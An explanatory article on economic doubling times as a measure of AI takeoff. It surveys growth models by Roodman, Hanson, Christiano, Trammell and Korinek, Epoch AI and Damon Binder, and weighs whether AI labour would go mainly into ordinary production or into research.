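# Economic doubling times as a measure of AI-driven growth, and where AI labour goes

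## What an economic doubling time is and how it became a measure of AI takeoff

An economic doubling time is the time an economy takes to double its inflation-adjusted output of goods and services. The world's yearly output is called gross world product (GWP). Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, dates the latest doubling of GWP to 2000 to 2019, so the world economy now doubles about every two decades.

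Some people who forecast the effects of advanced AI expect the economic doubling time to fall to a few years, and later to one year or less. They use it to describe the speed of "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to a dominant one. People who expect a takeoff disagree about whether to look for it in economic output. Some think AI systems and robots will mostly do ordinary production work, and that their effects will appear in gross world product as they spread. Others think most early AI labour (work that AI systems do in place of people) will go into AI research, where progress could speed up a great deal before output changed much.

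### Growth rates and doubling times

If output grows by a fraction R each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + R) years, where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.69.

| Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3% | 23 years |
| 15% | 5 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 100% | 1 year |
| 300% | 6 months |

Growth models usually use a continuous rate g, which compounds at every instant instead of once a year, so the doubling time is ln 2 / g. Continuous and annual rates are nearly the same when growth is slow, but they differ substantially at the rates in AI forecasts. For example, a continuous rate of 0.56 a year amounts to 75% annual growth, and the economy doubles in 1.24 years. Misreading that rate as 56% annual growth would give a doubling time of 1.56 years.

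Growth forecasts are easier to picture as doubling times than as percentages. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several forecasts with a historical trend of 2.07% a year, which doubles the economy every 34 years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.12 percentage points a year, which would shorten the doubling time to 32 years. In a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, full automation arrives over two decades and growth rises to 18%, a doubling time of 4.2 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests growth of 30% or more by the end of this decade, a doubling time of 2.6 years or less. Growth above 30% a year, about ten times today's rate, is often called explosive growth.

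### The long record

For most of history a doubling took centuries or millennia. In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, listed the doublings of world output since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next ones 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last of these ending in 1975. Then the trend turned. The following doubling took 20 years and the one after that longer still. (This version of DeLong's series leaves out a bonus for new kinds of goods, so its recent growth is lower than in official figures.)

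Christiano thinks the acceleration will probably resume, with the economy doubling in ten years, then five, two and one, though he has little idea whether that begins in 2025 or 2075. One reader of the post argued instead that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew at about 6% a year around 1965 but only about 3.5% three doublings later, and never before had growth been slower after three doublings. Christiano's answer, in effect, is that extending forty years of slowdown forever is also speculative, and feels like common sense only because we have lived through it. That seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether growth will accelerate again.

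Roodman fitted a statistical model of the long acceleration to estimates of gross world product going back to 10,000 BCE. In the model, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, roughly as output to the power 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore raises the growth rate by about 46%, and the next doubling takes about a third less time than the last. Because doubling times shrink by a fixed proportion, they add up to a finite total, and the fitted curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman takes this as a hint that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look, though he does not believe output will become infinite.

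All such exercises rest on thin data. DeLong estimated output in the distant past from population, assuming that people lived near subsistence. An early "doubling of output" is therefore largely a doubling of the number of people, which is itself a guess. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, apparently Roodman, wrote that with data this bad, elaborate mathematics is not obviously better than verbal argument.

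In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divides the same record into a few long periods of steady growth, each with its own doubling time, separated by rare jumps, rather than treating it as one continuous acceleration as Roodman does. In his preferred version of the model, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, farming every 909 years and industry every 6.3 years. Each jump made growth more than a hundred times as fast. If the next jump is of a similar size, the economy would then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

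That well-known figure is fragile. Hanson also tried a simpler version that adds the modes together, and it fits nearly as well (an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%). Its forecasts for the next doubling time range from about 0.05 years to 4 years. The range comes from a handful of past jumps, including one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. Hanson's December 2000 revision gives a doubling time of days, and his later post *Testing My Growth Model* gives one of a month or less, within about a century.

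The preferred version also overestimates recent growth. Its formula puts growth midway between the two modes' rates when industry overtakes the older mode, around 2020. That works out to about 5.5% a year, or a doubling every 12.5 years, but the actual doubling to 2019 took 19 years. Hanson had already found his dates less reliable than his rates. When he refitted the model to data ending in 1900, industry's doubling time hardly changed, but the changeover moved to 2060.

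### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

Before 2018, people who argued about takeoff mostly measured it by the time between levels of machine intelligence. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes to days. It was often unclear what would count as the start or end of a takeoff.

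Christiano proposed a test that anyone with GWP figures could apply. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes the definition from his essay, under which takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. If no four-year doubling comes before the one-year doubling, takeoff is fast. "Slow" is relative here, since a four-year doubling means average growth of 19% a year, and the whole slow takeoff would fit inside Bostrom's moderate class.

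Christiano chose output for two reasons. The first was that very powerful AI would have many effects, and faster growth is a simple one that should track the others, including military advantage. The second was that he thought both sides expected extreme growth eventually but disagreed about what the world would look like just before it. He held that a somewhat worse version of a technology is easier to build, comes earlier and has almost as much impact. AI too weak to double the economy in a year might therefore still raise growth to 50%, perhaps some years earlier, and the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that AI had already transformed.

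Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the fast view, went through the essay line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He was happy to bet against a four-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. He expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He rejected the step from "almost the same technology" to "almost the same impact". He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. He also thought laws and slow institutions would keep weaker AI out of much of the economy, whatever it could do. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee argument in the essay, writing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will build AI systems to be useful at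 every stage. Yudkowsky thought this replaced the only observed case with a hopeful guess.

The definition does at least separate the two positions. A 2026 review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still uses it for the economic side of takeoff, but treats the speed of gains in AI capability as a separate question. Tom Davidson's takeoff report for Open Philanthropy instead measures the time between AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact and AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks. Others, including the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, reject economic growth as a measure of takeoff. Kokotajlo argues that AI could carry the world past a point of no return before GWP growth picks up.

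In a study with Kokotajlo as corresponding author, the research group AI Impacts searched the GWP record for growth as abrupt as a fast takeoff. The group looked for every doubling of output that took less than a quarter as long as any earlier doubling, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in 4,000 years or fewer. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or fewer, though the records for that period are sparse. The three centuries after 1300 come close, but output had fallen in the two centuries before, so part of that growth was recovery.

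Both cases occurred during the long spread of farming. The industrial revolution does not qualify, because growth had been picking up for centuries beforehand. This agrees with Hanson's model, in which the change to farming is sharp and the change to industry is gradual. But the two findings rely largely on the same DeLong estimates, so the second adds little support to the first. A fast takeoff would have a loose precedent, but in the period with the least reliable data.

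### When a fast sector moves the whole economy

A sector can double every year for a long time before it noticeably affects GWP. Suppose that AI makes up 1% of world output and doubles yearly while the rest of the economy stays constant. After one year, total output has grown by 1%. Total output doubles from 100 to 200 when the AI sector has grown from 1 to 101, which takes about 6.7 years. About half of that growth comes in the final twelve months, when the total rises by 34%. A sector that started a tenth as large would take about ten years, only 3.3 years longer, if it kept up the same pace.

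Hanson observes that parts of the economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as they are limited by the size of the total economy. When he wrote, computer hardware had doubled every one to two years for decades, while world product took about 15 years to double. In his account, a fast-growing process very rarely changes the economy so thoroughly that the total begins to grow at the same rate as that process.

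The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* used this arithmetic to criticize Christiano's definition. If AI grows quickly from a small base, it adds little to GWP until shortly before it accounts for most of it, so a gradual advance in the technology could look like a sudden jump in output. Christiano replied with an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table holds human output at 100 for simplicity.

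| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| −3 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| −2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| −1 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

World output first doubles in a single year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Over the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, so world output almost doubles. In practice, human output would also have grown a little in those years, enough to complete the doubling, so takeoff barely counts as slow by the definition.

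A growth factor of three is therefore close to the dividing line between fast and slow takeoff. If AI output quadrupled each year, the first one-year doubling of world output would begin when AI output was only half of human output. World output would have risen by about 50% in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would be fast. If AI output grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, world output would nearly triple in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would clearly be slow.

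Christiano thought that the output of AI systems was already growing faster than threefold a year, which implies a fast takeoff in the simplest model, but he expected several things to slow takeoff. People and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this complementarity, AI systems' weakness at long tasks, would by itself make takeoff unambiguously slow. Computers and other capital also grow more slowly than the supply of AI labour, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the discoveries. Part of the recent growth in AI came from rising investment, which cannot keep multiplying once the sums are large.

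On the other hand, few people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. If half of all AI labour went back into improving AI, progress would speed up once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. When he wrote the 2018 essay, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. He later raised it to 40–50%, with almost all of that on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, and less than 10% on the kind of abrupt leap Yudkowsky has in mind.

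Whether a takeoff counts as fast or slow also depends on how output is measured. Christiano expected some reasonable measures to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on the value assigned to AI research relative to other mental work. He most wanted to know how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. A slow takeoff would be very likely if that revenue were in the tens of trillions of dollars a year. If it were only tens or hundreds of billions, the speed of the takeoff would depend on how one values speculative investment in AI.

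### Two feedback loops

Growth at these rates needs a process that feeds on its own results, and the literature proposes two. In the production feedback loop, AI systems and robots staff factories that make chips, robots, power equipment and more factories, which raise the next round of output. Today a new factory needs human workers, whose number grows slowly however well the factory does. If machines can do the work, the economy can manufacture its own labour. The doubling time then depends on how long a stock of machines takes to produce its own equivalent and on how much of the output people consume. If the stock could double in a year with everything reinvested, it would take two years with half reinvested. Hanson cites a formal model in which computers replace most human labour and the doubling time falls to a year or so. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse,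 2025) calls very fast growth of this kind an industrial explosion. Because factories and robots are goods, each round of production counts towards GWP as it happens.

In the research feedback loop, AI systems find better algorithms, which let the same computers run more or abler digital researchers, who then look for the next improvement. But ideas tend to get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Researchers express this as the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the cumulative effort put into it. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, estimates from past work on algorithms allow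 for either, with a good chance that r is above 1, though even then the loop slows when it meets some other limit. The loop doesn't require new factories, but experiments still need computing power. It first produces better AI inside the companies that build it, which adds little to GWP until someone uses that AI for other work.

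## The case that growth comes from AI doing ordinary production work

Some economists and forecasters expect AI to do mostly production work. They think it will transform the economy much as earlier machines did, but by taking over far more jobs, from keeping accounts to building houses. AI would do research too, but research is a small occupation compared with all the others combined. They agree that new technology matters in the long run, but doubt that faster research is the main way AI will raise output. They also expect people to notice the change in their own jobs well before growth becomes explosive.

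### From fixed labour to machines that replace it

Capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) normally runs into diminishing returns because it needs people to work with. A haulage firm with one driver gains little from a second lorry. If capital earns a third of all income, as it roughly does in rich countries, then in the usual textbook model doubling the capital stock with the same number of workers raises output by only 26%. But twice as much capital wears out each year. Eventually all saving goes to replacing worn-out capital, and growth stops unless technology improves. With a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5% a year, this happens when capital is worth four years of output.

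Now suppose machines can do every job, including the driver's. A second self-driving lorry is as useful as the first, and doubling the capital stock doubles output:

Y = AK

Here Y is yearly output, K is the capital stock and A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If the economy invests a fraction s of its output, and a fraction d of its capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by sAK − dK a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

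g = sA − d

This rate does not fall as capital accumulates, so the economy can keep growing even if technology stands still.

How fast it grows is another matter. In the United States, capital is worth roughly three years of output, which would make A one third. With depreciation at 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Share of output saved | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 42 years |
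| 40% | 8.3% | 8.3 years |
| 70% | 18.3% | 3.8 years |
| 100% | 28.3% | 2.4 years |

At an ordinary saving rate, this fully automated economy would grow more slowly than the real economy does now. Explosive growth needs either very heavy reinvestment or machines that produce their own value much sooner. To grow by 30% a year while saving 20% of its output, an economy would need capital that produces its own value in under eight months.

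Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A as the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Today's ratio of capital to output is a poor guide to A because it comes from an economy in which people do most of the work. Other researchers try to estimate A from industry input-output tables. If engineers keep raising A, the growth rate also rises, so the stock of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

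### What a machine worker costs

Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* was an early attempt to estimate this growth. His model contains ordinary capital, computers that help people with their work, and machines intelligent enough to replace people. He assumes that computer prices halve every two years, that general technology improves by 1% a year and that the population grows by 1.5% a year. To be cautious, he also assumes that doubling every input less than doubles output. Before machines can replace people, the economy grows at 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Afterwards it grows at 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. If people kept enough jobs for human labour to retain a fifth of its former weight in production, the economy would double every 27 months.

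Almost all of this jump comes from falling computer prices, so the 18-month figure depends mainly on a forecast about hardware. In the model, labour, which used to grow only as fast as the population, becomes something investors can buy at a price that halves every two years. Hanson's formula gives growth of about 4.3% after the transition if computer prices stay constant, and 21%, a doubling in 3.4 years, if they halve every five years.

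Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Moving less than one percentage point of labour's weight from people to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. When he moved a full point, steady growth became impossible and the model economy accelerated without limit. A model this sensitive is hard to use for forecasting. Hanson kept to the slower version so that nobody could attribute his conclusions to an unusual assumption.

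More than two decades later, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI asked instead how cheap an AI worker would have to be to produce explosive growth (*Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, 2023). In their simplest model, technology does not improve and the economy divides its investment between ordinary capital and AI workers. Growth is proportional to the saving rate, s, and a tenfold rise in the cost of an AI worker cuts growth to a fifth of its previous rate. Using US figures, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7). They estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second and that computing on that scale costs about $15,000. At that price, a saving rate of 20% is enough for growth of 30% a year.

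The result depends mostly on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the true figure is 10^16, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest its entire output to grow by 30% a year. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu say that if the machines wear out at 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. The 40% figure seems more realistic, since their own cost estimate assumes that a chip lasts three years. The required rate could also be lower, because they expect hardware prices to keep halving about every two and a half years, and software could end up using computing power more efficiently than the brain does.

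Erdil and Besiroglu have another argument that does not require full automation. Suppose machines do 90% of tasks at negligible cost and all other resources move to the remaining 10%. Under middling assumptions about how easily one task can substitute for another, output rises a hundredfold. Spread over ten years, this one-off gain would mean growth of 58% a year, or 26% a year over twenty years. But the calculation assumes practically unlimited machine labour on the automated tasks, and when they wrote, all the world's computers could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most. They consider this argument weaker than the others.

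A less familiar objection is that AI workers would produce more of the same goods for the people already here, who might run out of uses for them. When a population doubles, by contrast, the new people want the same food and houses as everyone else. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude without new technology, provided that natural resources held out. A hundredfold rise would be between six and seven doublings, so the objection has little force against the first few.

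They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They think regulation could delay it but is unlikely to prevent it. Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers carried the technology abroad.

### Automating production and automating research

Trammell and Korinek set out what these models have in common. The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. If it is above 1, capital can drive growth on its own, even if machines are imperfect replacements for people. Output then grows much faster and wages' share of income falls towards zero, unless people save almost nothing or machines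 take a very long time to reproduce their own value.

Trammell and Korinek call this result robust because the obvious ways to avoid it mostly fail. Under standard assumptions, saving cannot fall quickly enough as people grow richer to stop the acceleration. Land and other natural resources cannot multiply as machines do, but they earn less than 5% of income. If their share stayed at 5% and technology improved by 1% a year, long-run growth would rise from 1.5% a year before automation to 20% after it, a doubling every three and a half years. The machines also don't have to be cheap at first, because if wages keep rising while the price of a robot stays the same, robots eventually become worth buying.

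Fast growth might not require machines to replace people everywhere. If machines can build more machines, capital multiplies rapidly even if consumer services still need human staff. In one version of the model, where capital has a weight of one third in making consumer goods, a capital stock that doubled every four years would let consumption double every twelve. This result depends on a rather special assumption about how capital and labour combine. If capital is harder to substitute for labour in consumer services than this assumes, human labour continues to limit consumption.

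The outcome is much less certain if AI takes over research while people still do the production. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research effort in the US economy has yielded about a third of a doubling in technology. If research were automated, research effort could grow with the stock of capital. Better technology would then raise output, which would pay for more machines and more research, but each round would add only a third as much as the one before. In total, a doubling of the population would eventually raise technology by half a doubling, compared with a third of a doubling without automation. With population growing at 1% a year, long-run growth in output per person would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

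As with AI software, the loop sustains itself only if the returns to research effort are at least 1, rather than a third. Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why automated research might achieve this. Companies could run many copies of the best AI researcher, whereas each extra human recruit tends to be less able than the last. One large system might find ideas that many separate minds would miss. Measured returns in chip design and AI software are also far above the average for the economy. But research may depend on information that only everyday production generates, in which case the pace would again depend on output.

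Even a feedback loop that eventually fades could run fast for a while. If software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that capacity has been doubling every ten months. The fast period might last long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else. So Trammell and Korinek think automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to make growth more explosive than automating production could.

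Their robust result holds only if machines can replace workers well enough, and they do not estimate how likely such machines are. The economic data do not show them yet. The 2025 revision of the paper reports that capital and labour still complement each other, growth is not rising, and language models have raised productivity only modestly.

### How much past growth came from research

In 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett, a colleague at Epoch AI, argued against the idea that AI will matter mainly through research and development (R&D). Their Epoch AI article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, responded to heads of AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had stressed what AI could do for science. Erdil and Barnett thought this emphasis had become influential without a rigorous economic argument behind it.

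Erdil and Barnett start from US statistics showing that output per hour worked rose by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after accounting for extra labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those points to privately funded R&D. The economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens estimate that public R&D caused a quarter of total factor productivity growth, which adds another 0.2. Private and public R&D together account for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest of total factor productivity growth to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

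Erdil and Barnett check this against spending. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private R&D, a ratio of five to one, and capital deepening contributes about five times as much to productivity growth as private R&D does. But companies invest according to the profit they expect. If most of the benefit of research goes to others, as Erdil and Barnett themselves believe, spending is a poor measure of research's value to the whole economy.

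Erdil and Barnett argue that AI would create the most value by automating ordinary work, because that is the labour that costs the most. The US economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A 1% increase in all labour raises US output by about 0.6%, while they estimate that a 1% increase in R&D raises it by about 0.12%. Companies would also have more reason to automate ordinary work, since they can charge for it but keep only part of the gains from research. Producers could then reinvest the extra output in more machines and learn from producing more, until growth reached perhaps ten times today's rate or more. Erdil and Barnett call this a "general automation explosion".

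Proponents of this view accept that AI used only for research would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's work, and they think limited computing power would probably cut short any runaway improvement in AI software.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu have since founded a company, Mechanize, which aims to automate all work. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its launch announcement, in which the company bets that most of AI's value will come from "automating ordinary labor tasks". The founders therefore have a financial interest in the argument, though anyone can check its figures. They do not claim that the change is close, and Erdil and Besiroglu told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was about three decades away. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements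 on AGI timelines*, Erdil and Barnett give timelines that differ by a factor of two or three.

### Whether a fifth is the right share

The usual objection is that research benefits people who never paid for it. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, notes that unexpected beneficiaries often gain more than the people the research was meant to help. The estimate for public R&D accounts for these benefits within the United States, because it relates government research to the productivity of the whole country. But the sample is small, with data from only one country over about 70 years.

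Foreign research is harder to deal with. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues point out that research in one country can in principle raise productivity everywhere. A discovery made in Germany and used in Ohio adds to American growth, but American R&D did not produce it. Erdil and Barnett would attribute much of that gain to the spread of knowledge, but someone had to discover that knowledge first. Their estimate of one fifth covers only American R&D, so the share due to all research must be larger.

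How much larger is unclear. *May 2025 Updates* (Clancy 2025) uses a benchmark in which R&D causes all growth in US income per person, so that 1% more R&D in a year adds 0.018% to income. An estimate by the economist Arnaud Dyèvre implies that raising total R&D by 1% through government funding increases productivity by about 0.053% after five years, nearly three times the benchmark. Taken literally, this implies that research caused more growth than occurred, and the two figures may not cover the same span of time. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that research's share of growth is above a fifth.

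Statisticians may also miss some research. The economist Jonathan Haskel notes in a blog post (Haskel 2025) that under European accounting rules, software written during R&D counts as software investment. Under such rules, part of the contribution of research is recorded under capital. The post also shows that British R&D is fairly small compared with other intangible investment, which supports Erdil and Barnett. The think tank ITIF also supports them, holding that domestic R&D is not the main driver of national productivity growth. But in *Innovative Resources Moving to Large Firms Isn't Reason for Slowed Productivity Growth* (2025), ITIF adds that some research, such as work on drugs for rare diseases, has social value that productivity figures do not capture.

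A study by the economist Teresa Fort and coauthors also gives Erdil and Barnett some support. According to a summary by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), American firms still get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, and turn them into growth about as well. The summary says their growth has slowed because of trends that affect all firms regardless of their ideas. If that is right, forces outside research have a large influence on growth. The finding also contradicts the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, which several of the models above rely on.

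Erdil and Barnett anticipated the point about spillovers. They argue that R&D can't explain most of the variation in productivity between countries and periods, because too many other things affect it. Even if one credits all productivity growth to research, as Bloom and colleagues do, a 1% increase in R&D raises output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labour.

This reply omits a problem with how growth accounting treats capital. Growth accounting attributes half of productivity growth to capital deepening, but as long as production needs workers, capital deepening gradually stops unless technology improves. Firms kept buying equipment largely because technology kept making it worth buying. If labour has a weight of 0.6 in output, each point of total factor productivity growth eventually supports about 1.7 points of growth in output per worker. The 0.4 points that Epoch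 AI attributes to research would then account for about 35% of productivity growth. If research caused all total factor productivity growth, its share would be 70%.

The case for automating production still holds after this correction, because once machines can replace workers, capital can keep multiplying without new technology, whatever drove growth in the past. But the correction weakens the inference that research would add little.

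### Small and large amounts of AI labour

The figures 0.6 and 0.12 also correspond to different amounts of AI labour. The first is for a 1% increase in all labour and the second for a 1% increase in R&D, which takes far less AI labour because research employs so few people. The next table applies Erdil and Barnett's figures to equal amounts of AI labour. It assumes that one worker in twenty does research, each AI worker matches a human one, capital stays fixed, and research has had time to take full effect.

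| AI labour added | All in production | All in research (effect 0.12) | All in research (effect 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of today's workforce | 1.03 times today's output | 1.09 times | 1.23 times |
| Equal to today's workforce | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 100 times today's workforce | 16 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |

A small amount of AI labour does more good in research, even on the lower estimate of what research is worth. As the amount grows, research runs into diminishing returns sooner and production overtakes it. On the lower estimate this happens when AI labour is about three quarters the size of today's workforce, and on the higher one only when it is nearly 20 times the size. These figures are crude because they apply formulas far beyond the range of the data. Research also needs laboratories and equipment, which would lower the figures for research. Still, Erdil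 and Barnett's claim seems to fit an economy full of AI workers better than the early years, when such workers are scarce, though they claim that it holds at every stage.

The research workforce has always been small and slow to train, so its past contribution to growth may also be a poor guide to what a very large and sudden increase in AI researchers could do. Epoch AI answers that machines have already taken over a good deal of research, including calculation, laboratory routines and some programming, and science did not speed up dramatically. Erdil and Barnett infer that research tasks depend heavily on one another, so speeding up some of them achieves little while people do the rest.

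If they are right about that, automating the last human tasks should achieve a great deal, unless experiments then become the limit. They expect this to happen in AI research, where experiments need computing power, but they say they know of no good estimate of how far researchers' effort can make up for a shortage of computing power. Ho and Whitfill, two other writers for the same organisation, later concluded in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the evidence on this question is weaker than most people realise.

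## Estimating how fast a fully automated economy could double

In the formula g = sA − d, growth depends on how much a unit of capital would produce if machines did all the work. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tried to estimate this from industrial statistics in a 2026 series of forum posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He asked how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work, production methods stayed the same, and all spare output went into building more capacity.

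He estimates that output in the United States could double about once a year. In May 2026 he revised his assumptions about robots and computing, which lowered the growth rates somewhat. He says he wrote the appendices, which contain most of the data work, with heavy help from AI, and that they are less polished than the rest.

### What input-output tables record

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The column for aluminium, for example, lists the electricity, ore and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assembles the tables using a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. The latest tables cover 2017. The entries are in dollars, but they follow physical quantities fairly closely because the tables divide the economy into about 400 industries.

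The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

How fast an economy can grow depends on its industries' buildings and equipment as well as their purchases. Binder therefore adds data on how much capital each industry holds per dollar of yearly output, and on which industries make that capital. He also adds depreciation, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures. Including the roads, waterworks and public power plants that industry relies on, the capital totals about $34 trillion.

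The capital data are coarser than the data on purchases. They cover only about 70 broad industries, so the calculation assigns each of its 398 detailed industries the figure for its broad industry. The capital data also leave out land and inventories.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. The calculation uses these quantities:

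- x is the list of yearly outputs, with one number for each industry.
- A is the table of purchases. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that industry j uses up in making one unit of its own product. (It is not the A in Y = AK, which was a single number.)
- B is the table of capital needs. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount of good i that industry j must own in order to make one unit a year.
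- d and g are the depreciation rate and the growth rate, as before.

Producing x uses up Ax and requires a capital stock of Bx. If every industry grows at the rate g, the capital stock must grow at g as well, so the economy has to make gBx of new capital each year and dBx to replace what wears out. When people consume nothing, these three uses take up the whole output:

x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g for which some mix of outputs x satisfies this equation. Rearranging the equation gives x = g(I − A − dB)⁻¹Bx, where I is the identity matrix. The largest eigenvalue of (I − A − dB)⁻¹B is then 1/g, and the matching eigenvector is the mix of outputs that grows fastest. Binder's version differs only in giving each kind of asset its own depreciation rate.

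A case with two industries can be solved by hand. Suppose making a unit of machinery uses up 0.1 units of machinery and 0.2 units of energy, and making a unit of energy uses up 0.1 units of each. To make one unit a year, the machinery industry needs one machine and the energy industry needs two. Machines wear out at 8% a year.

Energy can't be added to the stock of machines, so the economy grows fastest when it makes only as much energy as its industries use. If m is the output of machinery and e the output of energy, then e = 0.2m + 0.1e, which gives 20 units of energy for every 90 units of machinery. Producing this output uses up 0.1 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 units of machinery and leaves 79. The two industries own 90 + 2 × 20 = 130 machines, of which 10.4 wear out during the year. Replacing those leaves 68.6 new machines, so the growth rate g is 68.6 / 130, or about 0.53, and the economy doubles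 in 1.3 years. If people consumed half of the 68.6, g would fall to 0.26 and the doubling time would rise to 2.6 years.

Growth depends heavily on the mix of goods the economy makes. Suppose the same economy made 50 units of each good, and people used the spare energy at home. It would own 150 machines, more than before, but only 28 new ones a year would remain after replacements. It would grow at 19% a year and take 3.7 years to double, even though people consumed no machinery, because so many of its machines would be producing energy for homes.

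### Results for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the US von Neumann rate would be 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years, if labour cost nothing and industry kept its present operating hours. The actual economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest on replacing worn-out capital.

AI labour isn't free, so Binder adds two industries that supply it. One builds robot bodies, which other industries buy as capital, so they enter the equation through B. The other runs data centres and sells computing as a service, which enters through A. Replacing any worker with AI requires computing, and replacing a manual worker also requires a share of a robot.

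Binder assumes that a mass-produced humanoid robot costs $30,000. Today's models cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but they need roughly the same parts as a car, and Tesla hopes to sell one for under $20,000. A robot that worked around the clock at a human pace would do about $260,000 worth of work a year at a wage of $30 an hour, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. For computing, Binder relies on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second for the brain, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's figure. On that estimate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data centre, could replace 130 workers. The server's cost is less than 5% of those workers' yearly wages.

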